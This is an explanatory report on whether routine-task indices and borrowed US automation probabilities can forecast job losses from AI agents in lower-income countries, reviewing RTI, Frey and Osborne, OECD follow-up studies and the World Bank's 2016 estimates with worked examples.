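# Can routine-task indices forecast job losses from AI agents in lower-income countries?

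## Routine tasks, automation and what a forecast of job loss must get right

A routine-task index measures how much of an occupation's work follows explicit rules. Bookkeepers and assembly-line workers score high. Managers score low, and so do janitors, whose work is simple but hard to write down as a procedure. Since the early 2000s, economists have used these scores to identify which jobs computers and industrial robots would take over, at first in the United States and later in much poorer countries. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now raise the same worry about job loss. They can write, summarise and program, and companies use them to build agents, which are software that carries out multi-step work with little human direction. It is an open question whether a routine-task index can forecast who will lose work to these agents in lower-income countries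 (the World Bank's low- and lower-middle-income groups).

The answer matters most to governments that have little other evidence. A labour ministry in a lower-income country typically has a census or household survey that counts the clerks, drivers, farmers and other workers. The ministry seldom knows what tasks the clerks do or what software their employers have bought. With a routine-task index, an official can easily turn the counts into a forecast by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by its published score, usually derived from descriptions of American jobs, and adding up the results. The forecast may influence training budgets or the advice that schools give to leavers. If the scores rank the wrong jobs as most at risk, the money goes to the wrong people, and officials can't detect the mistake from the counts.

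### When a task passes to a machine

The theory behind these indices treats a job as a bundle of tasks. An accounts clerk enters invoices, chases late payers, answers the phone and explains discrepancies to the boss. Machines take over tasks, and what happens to the job depends on how many they take over and what the clerk does with the time saved. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a wide review of the field, sets out the standard version, in which a firm compares the cost of doing each task with labour and with capital, and picks the cheaper.

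For AI systems that comparison needs some care, because somebody usually has to check the output. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, both of them at the AI company micro1, count computing, retries, and the hours a person spends on review and correction. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, a model of an economy that rents its agents from abroad, divides the wage by what a worker produces in an hour, so that a badly paid worker who is also slow may not be cheap. Combining the two gives a simple rule. A firm hands the task to the machine when

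*a + v × w < t × w*

Here *w* is the hourly cost of a worker, *t* is the hours the worker needs for the task, *v* is the hours a person needs to check and correct the machine's version, and *a* is the price of the machine's work per acceptable result, including failed attempts. The machine is therefore cheaper wherever *w* is above *a / (t − v)*.

Take the job of reconciling a batch of supplier invoices. Suppose a worker needs an hour for it, checking the machine's version takes twelve minutes, and the computing costs $2. (These are invented figures, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.)

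| Case | Hourly wage | Cost with a worker | Cost with the machine | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-wage country | $25.00 | $25.00 | $2.00 + $5.00 = $7.00 | Machine |
| Low-wage country | $1.50 | $1.50 | $2.00 + $0.30 = $2.30 | Worker |
| Low-wage country, worker needs two hours | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.00 + $0.30 = $2.30 | Machine |
| Low-wage country, computing falls to $0.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 | $0.50 + $0.30 = $0.80 | Machine |

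The software is identical in the first two rows. It saves the high-wage firm $18 on every batch but would cost the low-wage firm an extra 80 cents, so it displaces a clerk only in the high-wage country. The break-even wage is $2.50. Low pay offers a clerk only weak protection, because automation can still save money if she works slowly or if computing gets cheaper, as it has been. If computing costs 50 cents a batch, the break-even wage drops to about 63 cents.

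Set-up costs have the opposite effect. Esposito and Zhang note that the savings must also cover any upfront cost of integrating the system. If connecting the software to the firm's ledgers costs $7,000, the high-wage firm recovers the money after about 390 batches. The low-wage firm in the last row saves 70 cents per batch and needs 10,000 batches, which a small trading company may never process. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) also finds that the incentive to automate depends strongly on the scale of deployment.

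Automation also affects wages. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) defines the saving from automation as the wage minus the cost of the AI, so when displaced workers push wages down, firms have less reason to automate further. In Levy Yeyati's model, wages fall until they reach a floor below which people will not take the job. Before then, displaced workers can move into services that still need a person, such as care, but for less pay. Once wages hit the floor, total paid hours can shrink. A forecaster who watches only the unemployment rate would miss the earlier fall in pay.

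### Routine and non-routine work

To apply the cost rule, a forecaster must first know which tasks a machine can do at all. For computers, economists took their answer from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They called a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if people do not understand its rules well enough to write them as code. They borrowed the explanation from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that we know more than we can tell. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but hardly any could explain the procedure step by step.

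Crossing this distinction with the one between cognitive and manual work gave them four cells, each with a prediction.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service (a bank teller's, for example). Prediction: computers replace much of the labour | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, testing hypotheses, persuading and selling, managing others. Prediction: computers make the worker more productive |
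| Manual | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly. Prediction: computers replace much of the labour | Janitorial work, truck driving. Prediction: little effect either way |

Economists now call the first kind of effect automation, in which technology does a task in place of a worker, and the second augmentation, in which technology helps the worker do the task. A routine-task index reduces the grid to one number per occupation, which rises with routine content and falls with non-routine content.

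Autor and colleagues paired the grid with a formal model in which computers and people are perfect substitutes in routine tasks, so the price of computing sets the wage for routine work. As computing gets cheaper, that wage falls one for one, and workers who are relatively good at non-routine tasks move into them. Non-routine work also benefits, because it uses routine work as an input. For example, a lawyer argues better with a thorough search of the case law.

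People who use the index often overlook two details of the 2003 paper that matter for agents. First, a machine can replace a worker without copying everything she does. Cash machines took over much of a teller's work, though they could not verify a signature or make conversation. Second, the line between routine and non-routine tasks depends on the date. Autor and colleagues wrote that non-routine cognitive tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves" to computerisation, and mentioned in a footnote that pattern-recognising software such as neural networks was under development but had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Medical diagnosis and legal writing were classed as non-routine because nobody around 2000 could program a computer to do them.

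### From a lost task to a lost job

Exposure is the extent to which a technology could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or new hiring because the technology does work that people did or would have done. An index measures exposure, which leads to displacement only if at least two other conditions hold: firms must find it worthwhile to adopt the technology, and the work they shed must outweigh any new work that follows.

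Accounting for adoption can drastically reduce estimates of job loss. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* estimates that firms would find it economically attractive to automate only about 11% of the pay that goes to tasks exposed to computer vision, though it predicts a considerably larger share once language models are included. For *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to rate 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies on whether current technology could credibly take over a meaningful part of the labour under local conditions. In low-income economies, 43.2% of all task-country pairs were exposed according to the US benchmark but not the local rating, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. The researchers did not observe tasks being automated, but the ratings did improve predictions of what technology firms use in countries held out from the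 analysis. A ministry that applies American scores unaltered would probably count many tasks that employers have no reason to automate yet.

The usual reference for the second step is *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019). It starts from the identity that the total wage bill equals value added times labour's share of value added. Automation affects both terms. It takes tasks away from workers, which always lowers labour's share in the industry (the displacement effect). It also lowers costs, which raises output and the demand for workers in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New technology also creates tasks in which people have the advantage, such as database design after the arrival of computers, and these raise labour's share again (the reinstatement effect). The combined effect on the wage bill can be positive or negative.

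Both outcomes have occurred in US history. When horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%, but demand for labour across the economy grew because industry was expanding. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987 displacement lowered demand for labour by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, nearly offsetting the loss. In the three decades after 1987, they estimate, displacement sped up to 0.70% a year while reinstatement slowed to 0.35%.

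Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument implies that the productivity effect is weaker in poor countries, because it is proportional to the cost saving, which is small where labour was cheap to begin with. In the invoice example, the high-wage firm and the low-wage firm with cheap computing each shed 48 minutes of work per batch, but the first saves $18 and can cut its prices or expand, while the second saves 70 cents. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies that are only slightly better than the workers they replace "so-so", give automated customer service as an example, and conclude that automation could well reduce the demand for labour where wages are low and labour is abundant. Low wages therefore delay displacement, but also weaken the productivity effect that would help offset it.

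Renting the machine from abroad weakens them further, since part of the saving leaves the country. Levy Yeyati calculates this effect using national accounts for Brazil, an upper-middle-income country, assuming wages have already reached their floor. If a foreign supplier has more than about 15% of the bargaining power over the saving, further use of agents in local services lowers the country's value added, however cheap the agents are to run. For export industries the threshold is about 66%, because exporters can respond to lower costs by selling more. Levy Yeyati had no data on the actual bargaining shares, so the contrast between the two sectors is more informative than either number.

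### What agents do that older software could not

Traditional software needs a programmer to foresee every step and exception, whereas language models learn to accomplish tasks from data, without hand-written instructions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A model trained on enough letters of complaint and good replies can answer a complaint that nobody anticipated. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, sees this as reversing his earlier scheme, in which computers followed rules flawlessly but could not handle tacit knowledge. In his view, AI acquires tacit knowledge well but is unreliable with facts and figures.

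Agents blur even that contrast. An LLM agent is a language model inside additional software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan, pursue a goal and act on other systems. If asked to find out why a supplier's account doesn't balance, it can open the ledger, search the email archive, run the sums in a spreadsheet program, draft a query to the supplier and wait for the answer. Rule-based software does the arithmetic, and the model does the reading and judging. One system can therefore cover both routine and nonroutine cognitive tasks, as well as the switching between them that used to require a person.

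The share of a job that AI agents can do is changing quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Errors in long tasks remain a problem, and they increase *v* in the cost rule.

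Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that the split between routine and non-routine tasks is no longer sufficient for judging the effect of generative AI. They propose sorting tasks into simple and complex instead, based on the knowledge and context a task requires, how clear its goal is and how far it depends on other tasks. Other researchers still give each occupation one score, but base it on what language models can do. The old index still has some use, because record-keeping is both routine and well within an agent's reach, so the two approaches should give similar ratings for many clerks. Their ratings differ for jobs such as programming, translation and legal drafting, which an index built on the 2003 grid implies are safe.

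### Work in lower-income countries

Most people in these countries farm, trade in markets, drive, cook, sew or build, often for themselves or a relative, rather than hold the kind of job in the invoice example. Economists call this work informal when it is self-employment or wage work outside labour law and social insurance, and informal work is the main form of work in most lower-income countries. Office jobs are few and mostly urban. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 0.4% in low-income ones.

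Even a small share of the workforce includes people a government may care about a great deal, such as graduates and workers in the few service industries that export. The index and the newer scores also disagree most about these people's occupations. For the rest of the workforce, the phrase "losing a job to an agent" fits poorly. A market trader, for example, has no employer comparing her wage with the price of software. Instead, she loses customers, or works longer for the same money when displaced clerks set up stalls beside hers, and an occupation table would show more traders.

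Garg and colleagues find that rule-based workflows account for more than half of the tasks they count as exposed in low-income countries, against about a quarter in high-income countries. This suggests that a routine-task index might suit poorer economies better than its age implies. They also find that more informal economies have fewer exposed tasks, but that technology would purely replace the worker in a larger share of them. That second pattern reverses once they adjust for income per head, so attributing it to informality itself is risky.

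### Four tests of a forecast

Because an index can be right about one thing and wrong about another, it helps to ask separately about direction, ranking, size and timing.

A forecast must get the direction right, meaning whether employment in high-scoring occupations falls compared with what would have happened without the technology. Employment can rise if lower costs bring in enough new business. The comparison is needed because a recession or a lost export market can also reduce employment in these occupations.

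A forecast passes the ranking test if occupations with higher scores lose more work than those with lower scores. This ranking is an index's most direct prediction, and it may be enough for a ministry dividing up a training budget. But an overall correlation can make the ranking look more accurate than it is. Nearly any measure of exposure to language models will place farm labourers below office clerks, and in a country with many labourers that alone produces a fairly high correlation. Ranking clerks, call-centre agents, accountants and programmers correctly against each other is harder.

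A forecast of job loss must get the size right, meaning the number of jobs, hours or hires that disappear. No index gives this number without further assumptions about wages, prices and demand. The usual shortcut is to count everyone in an occupation that scores above some cut-off, which treats exposure as displacement. Similar tools can also have quite different effects in different places. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite evidence that US companies adopting AI cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%, while in Denmark the measured economic effects stayed below 1%.

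Timing is the year in which the losses come. It depends on the speed of adoption, which also affects the size of the losses. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, a sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cuts hired hours by 4.6%. When the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by a quarter of a percent and then recover. Adoption in lower-income countries started late. Bengio and colleagues estimate that probably less than 10% of people used AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America when more than half the population did in some other countries.

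Early data on job losses can mislead in either direction. Payroll statistics record losses in existing firms promptly and new work late, as Esposito and Zhang show for the computer era. Between 1982 and 1998, new US firms added 2.78 million jobs a year while existing firms lost almost a million on net. They also found no relation between exposure to language models and US job flows up to the first quarter of 2026, but concede that slow adoption and no effect would look the same in those data. Where most new work is informal, it may never appear in payroll records, so a ministry that uses company accounts to date job losses also needs a household survey to find out where the workers went.

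## The US routine-task index and its forecasting record

Most economists turn the 2003 grid into a score using the index that Autor and Dorn (2013) built for *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*. Autor and Dorn wanted to explain a past change in American employment. After 1980, the best-paid and worst-paid occupations gained share and those in the middle lost it, a pattern economists call job polarisation. They suspected that computers were taking over the routine tasks in middle-paid occupations.

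### How the index works

The index is built from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a handbook in which US government analysts rated what thousands of jobs demand of a worker. Autor and Dorn used the 1977 edition to give each occupation three scores. Goos, Manning and Salomons later applied the same index to Europe in *Explaining Job Polarization* (2014), whose appendix lists the components. The routine score averages a rating for working to set limits, tolerances and standards with one for finger dexterity. The abstract score, which stands for non-routine cognitive work, averages a rating for directing and planning with one for mathematics. The manual score, for non-routine manual work, is a single rating for eye, hand and foot coordination, which drivers need a lot of and typists very little.

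The index, known as routine task intensity or RTI, combines the three:

*RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)*

This equals the logarithm of routine ÷ (manual × abstract). The table applies the formula to three occupations with invented scores between 0 and 10. The last column shows the result of plain subtraction.

| Occupation | Routine | Manual | Abstract | Routine ÷ (manual × abstract) | RTI | Plain subtraction |
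|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Programmer | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0.75 | −0.29 | −3 |
| Cleaner | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −3 |

The bookkeeper scores as the most routine, as expected. The programmer works to equally strict standards, but the abstract score lowers the programmer's total.

Because RTI uses logarithms, it depends on proportional differences between scores. Doubling the manual score lowers RTI by 0.69 whether the score goes from 4 to 8 or from 0.5 to 1, so small differences near zero can change how occupations rank. If the analysts had given the programmer 0.25 for manual work instead of 1, the programmer's RTI would have jumped to 1.10, well above the bookkeeper's, because of a rating for eye-hand-foot coordination, which has almost nothing to do with programming. With plain subtraction, the programmer's score would have risen only from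 −3 to −2.25. The formula is undefined when a score is zero, so Autor and Dorn set a floor, raising the lowest 5% of manual and abstract scores to the value at the fifth percentile. Office jobs tend to have very low manual scores, so the level of that floor partly determines how far their RTI exceeds that of other jobs.

The choice of ratings matters as much as the formula. Suppose the bookkeeper's 6 for routine work is the average of a 3 for standards and a 9 for dexterity, while the programmer's 6 is the average of a 9 for standards and a 3 for dexterity. If we drop dexterity, the bookkeeper's RTI falls to 0 and the programmer's rises to 0.12, so their ranking reverses. It made sense to count dexterity as a sign of routine work for a typing pool in 1977, but it is hard to see why it should count at all for software agents.

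Autor and Dorn then used RTI to measure how much of each area's employment was routine-intensive. They ranked occupations by RTI and classified the highest-scoring ones, which together held a third of US employment in 1980, as routine-intensive. An area's routine share is the percentage of its workers in those occupations. For example, a town with 14,000 of its 40,000 workers in them has a routine share of 35%. The measure counts an occupation just above the cutoff as much as one at the top, which makes it less sensitive to small errors in the scores but also cruder.

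### American local labour markets, 1980 to 2005

The study divides the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are clusters of counties where most people both live and work. Autor and Dorn asked whether zones with a larger routine share at the start of a decade changed differently over the following years. Because a zone's share might reflect a temporary local boom, they also ran the comparison using only the part of the share predicted by the zone's industries in 1950, long before offices had computers.

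Zones with more routine work adopted personal computers faster, and more of their less-educated workers moved into service occupations such as cleaning, restaurant work, child care and security. In these zones, pay grew at the top and bottom of the wage distribution relative to the middle, and more graduates moved in. Nationally, the share of working hours that people without a college education spent in service occupations rose by about half between 1980 and 2005.

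This is good evidence on the direction of change, because the routine share was measured before the changes it is meant to predict and several outcomes moved as the theory implied. It is much weaker evidence on the number of jobs lost. The method compares zones with each other, so it would not detect computers removing or creating the same proportion of jobs everywhere. The routine share predicted where workers would change occupation.

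### Routine work or offshoring

Offshoring could also explain the decline of routine occupations, because much of the work that firms in rich countries were moving abroad was routine too, such as assembly and data entry. If offshoring caused the decline, RTI was measuring exposure to offshoring rather than automation. The difference also matters outside rich countries, because offshoring moves jobs to other countries and automation does not.

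Goos and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other in 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. They measured hours worked in 21 broad occupations and gave each occupation its American RTI score, converted through a chain of classification tables. This assumes that a French clerk does roughly the same work as an American clerk. They offer some support for comparing occupations within Europe, since the same ones rank high or low in pay in almost every country. The assumption became far more important once others applied US scores to poorer countries.

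Goos and colleagues measured offshorability using ratings by trained coders who had judged how easily each job could be done from abroad. To check the ratings, they went through 460 news reports of European companies moving work abroad and identified the occupations in 415 of them. The coders' ratings matched actual offshoring better than the alternatives did. Offshorability and RTI had a correlation of 0.46, so the two overlap, but a regression can still separate them.

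RTI clearly explained changes in hours worked better than offshorability did. In a regression with both measures that held wages and industry output and costs constant, hours grew about 1.1% a year more slowly in occupations that were one standard deviation more routine. Over 17 years, that adds up to about 17% fewer hours. Offshorability had no detectable effect once RTI was included.

The researchers also asked how much of the change in each occupation's share of total hours they could reproduce with a single measure. All figures below are in percentage points.

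| Occupations | Actual change | Predicted from RTI | Predicted from offshorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight best-paid occupations | +5.62 | +4.46 | +0.33 |
| Nine middling occupations | −9.27 | −6.84 | −2.59 |
| Four worst-paid occupations | +3.65 | +2.38 | +2.26 |
| Office clerks | −2.06 | −3.63 | −0.44 |
| Machine operators and assemblers | −1.63 | −1.30 | −1.77 |
| Customer service clerks | +0.06 | −0.52 | +0.05 |
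| Drivers and mobile plant operators | −0.48 | +1.33 | +0.49 |
| Engineering and science professionals | +1.36 | +0.21 | −0.40 |

RTI does well for the three broad groups, reproducing between 65% and 79% of the change. It also gets the direction right for 17 of the 21 occupations, but it fits individual occupations less well. The predicted loss for office clerks is about three-quarters too large. The index implied a sizeable gain in share for drivers, who instead lost share. It also implied a loss for customer service clerks, the group closest to call-centre work, but they held their share.

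The predictions have two parts, and both depend on more than the index. Within an industry, firms use fewer routine workers for a given output. Between industries, the productivity effect offsets some of the job losses, because industries that rely on routine work become cheaper and sell more. Goos and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in an industry's relative price raises demand for its output by only about 4%, so the extra sales don't make up for the labour saved and the industry's share of employment shrinks. Office clerks lost 2.34 percentage points within industries and regained 0.28 because the industries employing them grew. For machine operators, about two-thirds of the loss came from the decline of the industries they worked in. Producing these numbers in 1993 would have required knowing how demand responds to price, as well as the RTI scores.

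### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the best-known forecast of the period, estimated a probability of computerisation for 702 US occupations without using RTI. It concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk, which many people read as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, with help from machine-learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford. They then described all 702 occupations using nine ratings from O*NET, the database that replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. The ratings represent work that was difficult for machines at the time, such as handling objects in cramped spaces, thinking originally, negotiating and caring for people. Frey and Osborne used the 70 labelled occupations to train a Gaussian process classifier, a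 statistical method that learns how labels vary with the ratings, and used it to estimate the probability that each occupation belonged in the automatable group. They classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high-risk and added up the workers in them.

RTI is based on signs that a job follows rules, whereas Frey and Osborne's method is based on obstacles to automation by any machine that experts could foresee in 2013. Finger dexterity, for example, raises an occupation's RTI because typists and assemblers have it, but lowers its probability of computerisation because robots are clumsy. Truck drivers have a low RTI, but Frey and Osborne gave heavy truck drivers a probability of 0.79 because self-driving vehicles had begun to work.

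The 0.79 probability for truck drivers is an estimate of how likely the experts would be to label the occupation automatable, not of how likely a driver is to lose the job. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, so the 47% is a measure of exposure rather than displacement. They also gave only a loose time frame of perhaps a decade or two.

### Why worker-level tasks gave lower figures

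Within three years, other economists had produced a much lower estimate while keeping much the same view of the technology. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The same economists identified the reason for the lower estimate in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017). The share of US jobs at high risk fell from 38% to 9% when they let the risk vary with what each worker did, instead of giving everyone in an occupation the same risk.

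Arntz and colleagues used PIAAC, an OECD survey that asks adults what they do at work. Two bookkeepers may give quite different answers if one enters invoices all day and the other also trains new staff and negotiates with suppliers. Arntz and colleagues argue that Frey and Osborne's approach treats both as equally replaceable, although high-risk occupations often include many tasks that are hard to automate.

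Part of such a drop can come from the cut-off alone. For example, if an occupation of 100 people has a probability of 0.75, all 100 count as high-risk because the cut-off is 0.7. A survey might then show that 40 of them do very repetitive work, with a probability of 0.90, and the other 60 have more varied jobs, at 0.65. The average is still 0.75, but the number counted as high-risk falls by 60%, to 40. Both the 47% and the 9% are therefore sensitive to a cut-off that nobody derived from evidence about job losses.

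A later, similar estimate was somewhat higher. Hyee, writing for the OECD, reports that Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) put 14% of jobs at high risk on average across countries, and 10% in the United States. Within five years, then, researchers had published US figures of 47%, 38%, 10% and 9%. These differed mostly because researchers counted workers differently, and only experience could show whether any of them was useful.

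### What happened to the jobs at risk

Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, compared the OECD's measure of the automation risk jobs faced in 21 countries in 2012 with employment growth over the rest of the decade. Employment grew in every country. It grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones.

If two occupations had each started the period with 100,000 workers, the high-risk one would have ended it with 106,000 and the low-risk one with 118,000. A planner would have helped school leavers by steering them towards the low-risk occupation, but would have been wrong, at least on average, to budget for mass redundancies in the high-risk one. According to Marrison's summary of the study for the US organisation SSTI, the workers whose prospects did worsen included clerical support staff, metal and machinery workers, and skilled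 agricultural workers.

The ranking did not predict which countries would have weaker employment growth. The OECD's policy brief on the study reports that countries with higher automation risk in 2012 had faster employment growth afterwards. Countries differed in many other ways, including how they were recovering from the financial crisis, so this does not show that automation risk is good for jobs. But it does undermine the common practice of ranking countries by their share of jobs at risk and expecting the biggest losses in those at the top.

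Low-educated workers were concentrated in high-risk occupations in 2012 and became more so. Yet their employment rate did not fall relative to that of other groups, mainly because their numbers shrank each year in step with the falling demand for their work. A forecast that held the supply of workers fixed would have predicted a relative fall in their employment rate that did not happen.

In a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel (2022) collected 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had given as examples of jobs in danger, and compared their growth with the Bureau's projections. Employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% in total between 2008 and 2018, almost exactly the projected 7.8%. This was slightly faster than US employment as a whole, so their share of all jobs barely changed.

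Although the totals agree, the errors for individual occupations are large in both directions. The next table lists some of Handel's occupations with Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Loan officers | 0.98 | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | +3.5% | +2.8% |
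| Retail salespersons | 0.92 | +8.3% | +0.5% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | +22.2% | +49.4% |

Four of the five occupations with a probability above 0.7 grew more slowly than the US average of 6.6%, so the ranking had some predictive value. But only telemarketing collapsed, and programmers, whom Frey and Osborne placed in the middle, had the second-worst result. The comparison is rough because the period begins five years before Frey and Osborne published, and because Handel chose occupations that writers had singled out, which are a poor sample of the whole economy.

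Frey and Osborne had complained that the Bureau's projections lag behind technology, and the table partly supports them. The Bureau expected telemarketer employment to fall by a ninth, and it fell by half. The Bureau also missed most of the fall in programmer employment. But it underestimated growth in customer service and translation, which might have seemed exposed to software because they are language work. A ministry could have used worse forecasts than these, but they would have badly misled it about some occupations.

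Handel also compared the losses implied by the 47% figure with past declines. If 47% of jobs vanished in 20 years, the typical decline would be about a quarter per decade. Of the 669 occupations he followed from 1999 to 2018, 15% shrank at least that fast. They were mostly small and held only 9% of jobs at the start. Just 21 occupations, with 1% of jobs, shrank by half or more per decade. Routine jobs can disappear quickly, but large occupations rarely did in this period.

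He gives several reasons why losses stayed small. Automated financial advice has existed since the early 2000s, yet the number of human financial advisers rose by 30% between 2008 and 2018, possibly because cheaper advice brought in customers who could not afford it before. Firms also gave workers new tasks when machines took over their old ones. Some forecasters also counted the wrong workers. The three million American drivers often described as vulnerable to self-driving trucks include delivery and sales drivers. Heavy truck drivers held only about 1.7 million jobs, and not all of those were on the long motorway routes that suit self-driving trucks best.

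Handel wrote before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and his outcomes end in 2019. They are a fair test of fears about the robots and machine learning of the 2010s, but the growth in translation and customer service jobs doesn't show that those jobs are safe from language models. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" also runs to about 2033. Agents may yet take over many of the jobs they listed, but the forecast would then have come true through a technology with different strengths from the one they described.

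### Explaining the past and forecasting the future

RTI has a stronger record than the 47% estimate, but mostly in explaining past changes in employment. Neither Autor and Dorn nor Goos and colleagues forecast which jobs would be lost next. They chose their formula when decades of results were already available, and Goos and colleagues estimated the effect of routineness from the same years that they then "predicted". Their model reproduced 74% of the decline in middling occupations, but this shows how well it fits the data used to estimate it, not how well it forecasts.

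In a check that comes closer to a forecast, they estimated the effect separately for 1993–2000 and 2001–2010 and found almost no difference. In both periods, an occupation one standard deviation more routine lost about 0.8% of its hours a year relative to the average. An economist who had measured this effect in 2000 and assumed it would continue would have had a decent guide to the next decade. But computers did much the same kind of work in both decades, so the stability of the effect is little reason to trust RTI for agents, which also do non-routine work.

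Even for older technology, the index could not have predicted some of the largest declines. American reporters and journalists lost 28% of their jobs between 2008 and 2018, though few would call reporting routine. Their employers had lost advertising to the internet, which no description of a reporter's tasks would have revealed. The 41% fall in programmers partly reflects how US statistics classify jobs, since they count programmers, who mainly write code to other people's designs, separately from software developers. Broecke, also at the OECD, cites growth of 51.3% in the wider group of information and communication technology professionals between 2012 and 2019, across the countries in Georgieff and Milanez's study. A forecast that "computing jobs" were safe would thus have been right for the group as a whole but badly wrong for programmers.

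The size of the effect also varied, even within Western Europe. One standard deviation of routineness reduced an occupation's hours by about 1.3% a year in the Nordic countries, Britain and Ireland, but by only about 0.5% in a central group that includes France and Germany. Goos and colleagues regard the evidence for such differences as limited, and the estimates are imprecise. Still, these are rich neighbours with access to the same computers, and their economists had nearly two decades of labour force surveys from which to estimate the effect. A ministry without such surveys would have to take both the routineness scores and the size of the effect from other countries.

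## The World Bank's 2016 forecast for developing countries

The best-known automation forecast for poorer countries relied on American scores. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016*, a study of digital technology, estimated that machines could do two-thirds of all jobs in developing countries in the coming decades, "from a pure technological standpoint". *Developing countries left behind by automation, research suggests*, an article on the news site Silicon Republic, lists national figures including 85% in Ethiopia, 69% in India and, among upper-middle-income countries, 77% in China and 72% in Thailand. The average for the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, was 57%.

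Ethiopia's place at the top is odd, since the poorest economies use the fewest computers. The Bank's explanation was that rich countries had already lost many of the jobs machines can do. The history of US farming partly supports this, as the number of farmworkers fell from 12 million in 1910 to 700,000 a century later. But tractors and harvesters replaced most of those workers before computers mattered much on farms.

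### How the Bank reached two-thirds

The Bank did not use a routine-task index for this estimate. It took the probabilities of computerisation that Frey and Osborne had published for US occupations in 2013, gave them to the matching occupations in each country, and averaged them:

*S = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + eₙpₙ*

Here *e* is an occupation's share of the country's employment and *p* is its probability of automation as estimated for the United States, so only *e* is specific to the country. The result, *S*, is an average probability, whereas Frey and Osborne's 47% for the United States is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 0.7. Silicon Republic compares the 47% with Ethiopia's 85%, although they measure different things.

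The Bank used something closer to a routine-task index to study past changes in employment. Following a typology that Autor published in 2014, it classed managers, professionals and technicians as non-routine cognitive workers; clerks, craft workers, machine operators and assemblers as routine workers; and service and sales workers, labourers and others in elementary occupations as non-routine manual workers. These groups are so broad that a village tailor who designs, cuts and sews each dress belongs to the same one as a machinist who sews one seam all day.

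The two measures also conflict. The next table lists four kinds of worker, with the Bank's group for each and Frey and Osborne's probability for the nearest US occupation.

| Worker | Group in the Bank's typology | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone salesperson | Non-routine manual | 0.99 |
| Shop assistant | Non-routine manual | 0.92 |
| Lorry driver | Routine | 0.79 |
| Customer service clerk | Routine | 0.55 |

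In the World Bank report's typology, the two sales workers are at lower risk from automation than the driver and the clerk, but according to the report's probabilities they are at higher risk. An official could therefore have used the report to steer school leavers either into shop work or away from it.

### Farmers and shopkeepers with American scores

In the poorest countries, a forecast of this kind depends mainly on the probability it gives to farmers. The US list of occupations has no entry for subsistence farmers, who grow food mainly for their own households. But the Bank gave them a probability of computerisation in one of its charts, so that figure must come from some kind of American farm work. Few of the tasks in that work are likely to match those of a subsistence farmer. An Ethiopian smallholder decides what to plant, saves seed, looks after animals, mends her tools and sells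 whatever the family doesn't eat.

The following example shows how much this one score can matter. All the numbers are invented.

| Occupation | Share of employment | Borrowed probability | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence farmers | 60% | 0.85 | 51.0 points |
| Shopkeepers and street traders | 20% | 0.90 | 18.0 points |
| Clerks | 5% | 0.96 | 4.8 points |
| Teachers, nurses and managers | 15% | 0.10 | 1.5 points |
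| Total | 100% | | 75.3% |

If the farmers' probability is 0.20 instead of 0.85, the total drops to 36.3%, even though neither the country nor the technology has changed. The clerks, whose work software can actually do, contribute less than five percentage points in either case.

Shopkeepers raise a similar problem. A coarse occupational table may give the same code to an American sales assistant and a woman with a kiosk in Addis Ababa. The assistant works for a store that can install self-service tills or move its business online. The kiosk owner chooses and buys her stock, gives credit to neighbours and keeps the profit, so she has no employer who could replace her with a till.

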